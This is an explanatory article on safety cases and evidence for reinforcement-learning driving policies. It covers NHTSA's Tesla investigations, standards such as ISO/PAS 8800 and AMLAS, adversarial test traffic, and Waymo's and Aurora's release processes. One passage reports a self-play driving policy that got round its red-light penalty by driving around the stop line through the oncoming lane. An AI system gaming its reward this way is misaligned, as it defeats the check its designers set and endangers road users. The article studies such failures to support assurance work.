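NHTSA has asked Tesla for much more information about individual decisions. The agency opened an investigation in October 2025 after cars using the system drove through red lights or into oncoming lanes. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) covers an estimated 2.9 million cars and 58 reports, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries. Several of the crashes happened at one intersection in Joppa, Maryland, which suggested a repeatable fault. Tesla has since taken action there.

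In *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), sent in December, NHTSA asked Tesla for a timeline of each crash, starting 30 seconds before the first traffic violation. Tesla has to state how the system classified the traffic light, whether that classification was correct and whether it conflicted with the map. Tesla also has to state what the car showed the driver and what movement it planned. NHTSA also requested the vehicle logs, recordings of the central display, test results and a history of software changes.

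Investigators can use these timelines to sort the crashes. If the system classified a red light as green, its perception was wrong. If it classified the light correctly and drove on, either the decision was faulty or the planner did not use the classification. A wrong classification may not have caused the car to drive on, because the same faulty features in the network could have produced both errors. Tesla could test this by replaying the scene and changing only the classification to red. If the car still drove through, the classification was a by-product, and correcting it would not make the next car stop.

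By March 2026, NHTSA had turned a second investigation into an engineering analysis covering about 3.2 million cars and nine crashes in poor visibility, one of them fatal, according to SicurAUTO.it. RDW says the European and American versions of the software are not comparable, so the results of either investigation may not apply in Europe.

Much of what the authorities learn stays confidential. In October 2025, two Teslas with a driver assistance system switched on stopped in live freeway lanes in Florida and Arizona, and other vehicles hit them from behind. Both drivers died. Popa (2026) reports in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* that Tesla blacked out the crash description and the software version in the public copies of both reports as confidential business information. An outside researcher therefore cannot tell whether the two cars were running the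 same software, or what either had detected.

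## How is the evidence put together into a safety case?

Unlike an outside researcher who cannot see which software a crashed car was running, the maker can connect the crash with the tests that software had passed. The usual place to do this is the safety case, the structured argument that the new UN rules require makers to submit. The rules leave much of its content open, but every safety case consists of claims, arguments and evidence.

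A claim is a statement that can turn out to be false, such as "the car stops in time for a stationary vehicle". Evidence might be a test result, a proof or a record of who reviewed what. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. Aurora's *Safety Case Framework Development and Tailoring* (2021) calls evidence without a claim "simply trivia" and a claim without evidence baseless. The argument is just as easy to leave out. A thousand successful simulator runs support a claim about a real road only if someone has shown that the simulator behaves like the road, and test reports alone don't show whether anyone has.

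### A fragment for the following car

Suppose the developer of the following car claims that it poses no unreasonable risk of a rear-end collision on dry roads at up to 25 m/s. She first has to define "unreasonable". *Risk Management Core* (2023), a paper on risk terms in automated driving, treats acceptable, tolerable and reasonable risk as the same thing, and requires a defined limit to compare the remaining risk with. She might choose a limit of one collision per 10 million km, which she would have to defend. She then supports the claim with five narrower ones.

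| Claim | Evidence | Weak link |
|---|---|---|
| The reward does not favour tailgating | An engineer from another team has compared the gain from tailgating with the crash penalty | The policy may have learned something the reward does not suggest |
| The simulated car brakes like the real one | 200 braking runs on a test track | One dry track, new tyres, and no other drivers |
| The policy responds sensibly to gap and speed | An extracted decision tree, with a list of states where the network disagrees | The network drives the car, not the tree |
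| The policy brakes at 2.1 m/s² or more if the gap is 20 to 30 m and closing at 5 to 6 m/s | Interval bounds from a verifier | Covers single decisions and assumes correct measurements |
| The guard brakes before the gap becomes too short | A proof of the distance formula and tests of the guard's code | The sensor has to see the lead car, which must not brake harder than 8 m/s², and the brakes have to deliver 4 m/s² |

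The claim about the guard matters most. If the guard works and its assumptions hold, the car cannot hit the one ahead, whatever the policy does. The case therefore depends mainly on the sensor, the brakes and the 8 m/s² figure. The other four claims make it less likely that the guard has to act, but none of them shows that the car stays below one collision per 10 million km.

The failure rates of the two layers can be multiplied only if the layers fail independently. Suppose the policy alone would cause a collision once in 10,000 hours, and the guard fails to prevent one in 1,000 of those collisions. If the failures are independent, the car collides once in 10 million hours. But suppose one in ten of the policy's failures happens because the radar misses the lead car, and the guard uses the same radar. The guard then misses these too, and the car collides about once in 100,000 hours. At an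 average of 20 m/s, that is once every 7 million km, which is more often than the developer's own limit allows.

This is one more reason to include results with the guard switched off. In *Weakly Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Highway Driving via Virtual Safety Cages*, a policy that had trained behind a rule-based guard kept a time gap of at least 1.69 seconds in a critical test with the guard switched off, while a policy that had trained without the guard let the gap fall to 1.53 seconds.

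The five claims in the fragment also don't cover rear-end collisions in which another vehicle hits the following car from behind, perhaps because the following car braked unnecessarily. The developer can narrow the top claim to collisions in which the following car hits the one ahead, or add evidence about how often the car brakes hard without a reason.

### What the standards ask of a learned component

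Several voluntary standards apply to such a safety case, but the older ones are poorly suited to neural networks. ISO 26262, the main standard for automotive electronics and software, covers hazards caused by malfunctions. For the most critical software, it recommends tests that exercise every branch of the code. The formula that controls the following car has no branches, so a single test run achieves full coverage by executing all of it, but doesn't show how the formula behaves in other states.

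ISO 21448 (2022) covers hazards that arise without any malfunction. An example is a policy that brakes too late for a stopped car even though the hardware is sound and the code has no bugs. The standard classifies scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. Under it, the developer should reduce both the known and the unknown hazardous scenarios. According to *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020), avoiding unreasonable risk is central to both standards.

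ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends the two standards to AI in road vehicles. It calls for safety requirements on the AI component, control over its data, an assurance argument, and monitoring after release. Much of the guidance on data concerns collected datasets, so an RL developer has to work out how to apply that guidance to a simulator.

UL 4600 requires a safety case for the whole vehicle and lists many topics the case must address, including machine learning, but it doesn't prescribe a technology or set a pass mark for driving. It also requires independent assessment and safety performance indicators, which are measurements tied to particular claims. One indicator for the following car might be guard interventions, with a limit of five per 1,000 km.

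For machines generally, the technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) sorts AI by how well existing safety standards can be applied to it and by how it is used. The uses range from AI that is part of a safety function to AI that has no influence on safety. The warehouse robot that is steered by its policy and stopped by a conventional scanner falls in between, because the policy affects how often the scanner has to act. As a technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469 contains no requirements, but its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to include them.

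### York's method without a dataset

In *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021), the University of York gives more detailed instructions for the learned part of a safety case. Its method, AMLAS, has six stages, each of which produces a piece of the argument. The original assumes supervised learning, where developers train and test on labelled examples. Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, who also work at York, adapted it to RL in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025):

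1. The team decides which safety requirements depend on the learned component and describes where it will operate.
2. Engineers translate these into requirements on the component. An object detector might get a limit on missed pedestrians. A policy that controls the whole vehicle may need no translation, because its behaviour is the vehicle's behaviour.
3. In the original, the team now specifies and collects datasets. The RL version replaces them with a training plan, an internal test plan and a verification plan.
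4. The developers write the reward function, train the policy and run their own tests. They record the reward and the network's design in a development log.
5. A separate team verifies the policy, following a plan that the developers have not seen.
6. The team installs the policy in the vehicle and tests the whole system. It logs errors as sequences of states, since a policy's mistake may come well before its consequence.

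The third stage changes most. AMLAS requires data to be relevant, accurate, complete and balanced, and Imrie and colleagues apply the same four criteria to the simulator and the training plan. For the following car, the simulated radar must report what the real one would (relevance), and the simulated brakes must have the same delay as the real ones (accuracy). The lead car must sometimes make an emergency stop (completeness), and the policy must practise often enough in such states (balance). Balance depends on exploration, which the reward also influences. A policy that gets the most reward by staying 80 m back will seldom practise at 15 m. Imrie and colleagues acknowledge this overlap between the third and fourth stages and leave it to future work.

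In the worked example, a simulated delivery vehicle has to reach a goal without hitting an obstacle or staying too long in unsafe zones. The requirements are lax because the example only illustrates the method.

| | Required | Developers' tests | General verification | Starting near the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of trials | | 1,000 | 500 | 250 |
| Reached the goal | At least 60% | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% |
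| Average steps in unsafe zones | At most 20 | 15.9 | 15.5 | 23.5 |
| Hit the obstacle | At most 10% | 7.6% | 5.4% | 7.6% |

The policy passed its developers' tests and the general verification, but failed two of the three requirements in targeted trials that started near the obstacle. Without these trials, the policy would have gone on to deployment. Imrie and colleagues conclude that the team should go back to the third stage.

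An assessor would object to some of this evidence. With 1,000 trials, a result of 60.2 per cent has a margin of error of about three percentage points, so it does not establish a success rate of at least 60 per cent. For the same reason, 57.6 per cent in 250 trials does not prove that the rate is below 60 per cent. The requirement on unsafe zones limits every mission to 20 steps, but the tests report averages, and many missions could exceed the limit even with an average of 15.5. The paper also swaps two codes in its conditions for the model-checking software. As printed, the conditions require the vehicle to hit the obstacle in at least 60 per cent of missions. This is probably a slip in the write-up, since the reported results make sense, but in a real safety case someone would have to check.

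Published applications to RL are still few and small. Imrie and colleagues cite a team that wrote a safety case for an RL component in a Quanser QCar, a model car for laboratories. The team applied three AMLAS stages after the component was finished. An assessor can still find fault with the reward at that point, but the developers have to retrain the component to correct it.

### Traffic that has learned to cause crashes

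York's verification team guessed that starting near the obstacle would be difficult. Dangerous situations are harder to guess in dense traffic. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) used RL to find them, training the surrounding traffic rather than the car under test.

In the team's method, most simulated cars drive as people do in recorded traffic. At selected moments, a neural network makes one of them do something awkward, such as cut in or brake. Ordinary RL failed to learn this because almost nothing in normal traffic is relevant to a crash. In one comparison, the network learned to cause crashes after the team discarded the 99.3 per cent of steps that were not critical.

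A count of these crashes would greatly exaggerate the danger, so each one gets a weight:

crash rate ≈ (1/n) × sum of P(x)/q(x) over all tests that end in a crash

Here n is the number of tests, P(x) is the probability of the traffic in test x under normal driving, and q(x) is its probability in the test environment. Suppose lead cars brake at 8 m/s² in one out of 100,000 normal encounters, and the tester makes them do so in one out of ten tests. Each resulting crash counts as 1/10,000 of a crash. If 1,000 tests produce 20 such crashes, the estimated rate is 20 × 0.0001 / 1,000, or two per million encounters. At that rate, normal traffic would produce one crash every 500,000 encounters on average.

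Feng and colleagues compared the two approaches on a simulated two-lane highway, where each test was a 400 m drive. The car crashed in one out of 6.3 million drives in normal traffic and one out of about 310 in the learned traffic. To estimate the crash rate with the same precision, the team needed 190 million drives in normal traffic and 91,000 in the learned traffic. That is about 2,100 times fewer, and it reduces the distance from 76 million km to about 36,000 km. Without retraining, the same traffic also made testing a second model of car about 1,000 times faster, which matters to a developer who has to test every new version.

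### GIGAFLOW's three million kilometres

*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes Apple's simulator GIGAFLOW, in which up to 150 road users share one neural network, the policy being trained, and learn by PPO from each other's driving. The policy drove 1.6 billion km in under ten days on a computer with eight graphics processors, at a quoted cost of less than $5 per million km, or under $8,000 in total.

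Each copy gets its own random weights for the parts of the reward, so some are penalised only lightly for collisions or running red lights. No copy has access to the others' weights. Up to 5 per cent of the cars sometimes fail to detect other vehicles, and up to 10 per cent brake sharply at random. The policy therefore encounters many reckless drivers that nobody had to script.

The finished policy drove more than 3 million km on average between incidents, or 17.5 years of continuous driving. The paper cites one police-reported crash per 829,000 km for American drivers alongside this figure. An assessor should not compare the two, because for the long test the team reduced the random disturbances and set every driver to put safety first, which removed the reckless drivers used in training. All the other road users were also copies of the policy.

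Independent benchmarks provide a harder test. In 44,097 short scenes based on Waymo's recordings, the policy had 187 collisions. The team attributed 182 of them to the benchmark, for example because a scene began with two road users already overlapping. It published videos of the failures, which matters because an assessor should not have to rely on the developer's own judgement that those 182 collisions were unavoidable.

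### How the simulation gap affects both

Feng and colleagues call their estimate unbiased, meaning that it agrees on average with the result from normal simulated traffic. If real lead cars brake hard ten times as often as the traffic model assumes, the true risk from hard braking is ten times the estimate, and more tests make the estimate more precise without correcting it. If the model never produces a certain manoeuvre, weighting cannot account for it. The team also replaced the simulated vehicle with a real car, driven on test tracks among virtual traffic, but these tests cannot show how well the car's sensors detect real traffic.

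GIGAFLOW also leaves out most of perception, and Cusumano-Towner and colleagues say that researchers have to transfer such policies to reality before making claims about the physical world. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) began preparing to put a self-play policy on the road in Tartu, Estonia, by training on a detailed map of the city. On the main routes of CARLA, another simulator, their better policies scored about 30 out of 100, compared with 93 for Apple's. Their networks were a tenth of the size and had much less training, so the result does not refute Apple's, but the faults the researchers found are still instructive.

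Their reward subtracted points for crossing a stop line at a red light, which any reviewer would have approved. But in the simulator, the stop line spanned only the lane entering the junction. In about 16 per cent of the 110 red-light violations the team inspected, the car had gone around the line through the oncoming lane. To find this fault before training, a reviewer would have had to check the map's stop lines as well as the reward. Sisask and colleagues believe that Apple's reward for red lights was very similar, yet Apple's policy hardly ever ran red lights.

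Another fault would go unnoticed if the policy were tested only among copies of itself. The team set up 63 encounters between a car on a main road and one on a side road with a yield line. There were no collisions, but the car on the main road gave way in 59 per cent of the encounters. When the team hid the yield lines from the policy, its behaviour changed in only one encounter. The copies followed a convention of their own, which a human driver on the main road who expects the right of way would not know. *SPACeR* (2025) names this divergence from human behaviour as one of the main obstacles to using self-play policies on real roads.

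Developers can narrow both gaps. During training, Sisask and colleagues varied each simulated car's response to steering and acceleration by up to 10 per cent, without including the variation in the policy's inputs. Policies trained without this variation made no meaningful progress in CARLA. A small amount of human driving data can also help, as can more training maps. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), policies trained on 100 maps caused collisions in 28.9 per cent of tests against rule-based traffic. Adding 30 minutes of human demonstrations reduced the collision rate to 16.8 per cent. Training on 50,000 maps without human data reduced it to 3.8 per cent, which is still far too high for a public road.

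### How Waymo and Aurora approve a release

According to Waymo's *Safe to Deploy*, the company applies its readiness review before it releases safety-relevant software updates, moves into new areas or introduces new vehicles. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) lists the review's twelve criteria, which apply to the whole driving system and are not specific to RL.

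Some of the criteria concern whether Waymo has done its work properly, such as analysing hazards, testing every requirement and dealing with known bugs. Others concern how the car drives. One compares the car's collision avoidance in staged conflicts with that of a reference model, such as a driver who is sober and watching the road. For another, Waymo predicts collisions per million miles from real and simulated events and checks for deterioration since earlier releases. A criterion for impeded progress covers improper stops and slowing, which the safety case for the following car had overlooked.

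The owner of each method writes a report on the release. A committee of senior managers uses the reports to make a recommendation, and a Safety Board decides whether to approve the release. The board can also cap the fleet's mileage, restrict the weather or cities the cars drive in, and release the software to a few cars at first. These limits reduce the harm a faulty prediction can cause before the company notices it.

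Waymo has no formula for combining the twelve results. Favarò and colleagues say that no single criterion dominates, although a single event has blocked a release in the past. They leave out the targets, arguing that industry and regulators first have to agree on what to measure. Outsiders can therefore check whether Waymo's criteria are sensible, but not whether a particular release should have passed.

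Aurora builds its safety case from the top down, starting with the claim that its vehicles are acceptably safe on public roads. This claim rests on five others: that the vehicles are proficient, fail-safe, continuously improving, resilient and trustworthy. Aurora divides these until it reaches claims that its employees can support directly. It requires evidence about the product, such as test results, and evidence that people produced those results with enough rigour and independence. It also writes separate cases for different vehicles and operating domains. For example, the case for a truck that drives without an operator leaves out the claim that only qualified operators have access to the keys.

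Aurora published a 75-page safety report before its planned launch in Texas. FreightWaves' *Aurora unveils safety blueprint ahead of driverless truck debut* reports that an outside board advises the company and that the certification company TÜV SÜD had audited its safety management system. Such an audit covers the company's procedures but does not cover how the truck brakes.

### What survives retraining

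A safety case describes one version of a system. The developer of a learned policy has to keep the reward, simulator and settings used to produce each weights file, as well as the random seed, a number that fixes the random choices made in training. Without the seed, she cannot reproduce the policy.

Evidence applies to a particular weights file, not to the training recipe that produced it, because the same recipe can give different results when the random seed changes. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2018), Henderson, Islam and colleagues trained the same algorithm ten times with identical settings, changing only the seed. They averaged the runs in two groups of five, and the averages differed so much that they looked like results from two different algorithms.

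Developers often train several policies and keep the one with the best test results, which can make that policy look safer than it is. Suppose the following car's developer trains ten versions and tests each over a distance in which she would expect three collisions. Even if all ten are equally good, there is a 40 per cent chance that at least one will have no collisions, by luck alone. She has to test the chosen version again on new scenarios before she puts its record into the safety case.

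If she then changes the reward slightly and retrains, her evidence fares as follows.

| Evidence | After retraining |
|---|---|
| Review of the reward | Repeat it, which takes minutes |
| Comparison of simulated and real braking | Still valid, unless the new policy brakes in ways the track runs did not cover |
| Extracted tree | Extract it again and compare the two trees |
| Bounded braking response | Run the verifier on the new weights |
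| Proof of the guard | Still valid, but measure again how often the guard acts |
| Tests in learned traffic | Run them again; the traffic itself can stay the same |
| Miles on the road | No longer sufficient alone |

Because the two policies have only three inputs, she can also compare them directly by running both on the same grid of 1.3 million states and listing those where their accelerations differ by more than, say, 0.5 m/s². If they differ only at gaps above 80 m, she has a reason to keep using the old results for emergency braking at short range, provided the new policy does not get into emergencies more often. Nobody can make such a list for a camera-based policy. According to Favarò and colleagues, Waymo combines new tests with data from earlier releases that remain "behaviorally relevant". How far it can rely on the old data depends on what has changed.

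Regression tests lose some of their value with use. If a policy fails a test and the developers add that situation to the training, the next version will probably pass, but the test no longer shows how the policy handles a new situation. After sending the delivery vehicle back, York's verification team would need other difficult starting positions, because the developers would know about the trials near the obstacle.

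### The Nimrod and the case against safety cases

On 2 September 2006, a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft type had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009) found that the safety case had missed the danger of fuel reaching a hot air duct and had left many hazards open or unclassified. The people involved had assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for over thirty years, and they treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm this.

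In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argues that the method itself carries a risk of confirmation bias, because people who have to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is and explain away evidence that it isn't. She would have them try to show that it is unsafe. Suppose 3 of the following car's 200 braking runs show a strange delay. An engineer who wants to prove that the simulator is accurate may discard them as sensor errors, while one who wants to prove it wrong would investigate them first.

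Supporters of safety cases usually answer that someone independent should review them. At Waymo, a team that did not develop or carry out the safety methods writes the case, the owners of the methods check it, and another reviewer looks for bias. Favarò and colleagues describe this process as internal, so the reviewers work for the same company as the developers. Outside review is not sufficient either. QinetiQ was the independent adviser on the Nimrod's safety case, and Haddon-Cave found that the company had not done its job properly.

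Another answer is to write the doubts into the case. Engineers use the term "defeater" for a reason why a claim might be false. For the claim about the guard, one defeater would be "the radar may miss a motorcycle". It stays marked as open in the document until someone provides evidence against it, and an assessor can ask to see the open ones first. This comes close to what Leveson wants, but the writers still have to think of each defeater. Haddon-Cave himself wanted to keep the method, but with shorter documents called "risk cases", so that their writers would look for risks.

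Safety performance indicators can expose a false claim even if nobody doubted it beforehand. If the guards intervene more often than their limit of five times per 1,000 km, the developer has to find out why, however convincing the original argument was. But she also chooses what to measure, and if she counts only collisions and interventions, she will miss a policy that follows other vehicles far more closely than she intended but stays just short of triggering the guard.
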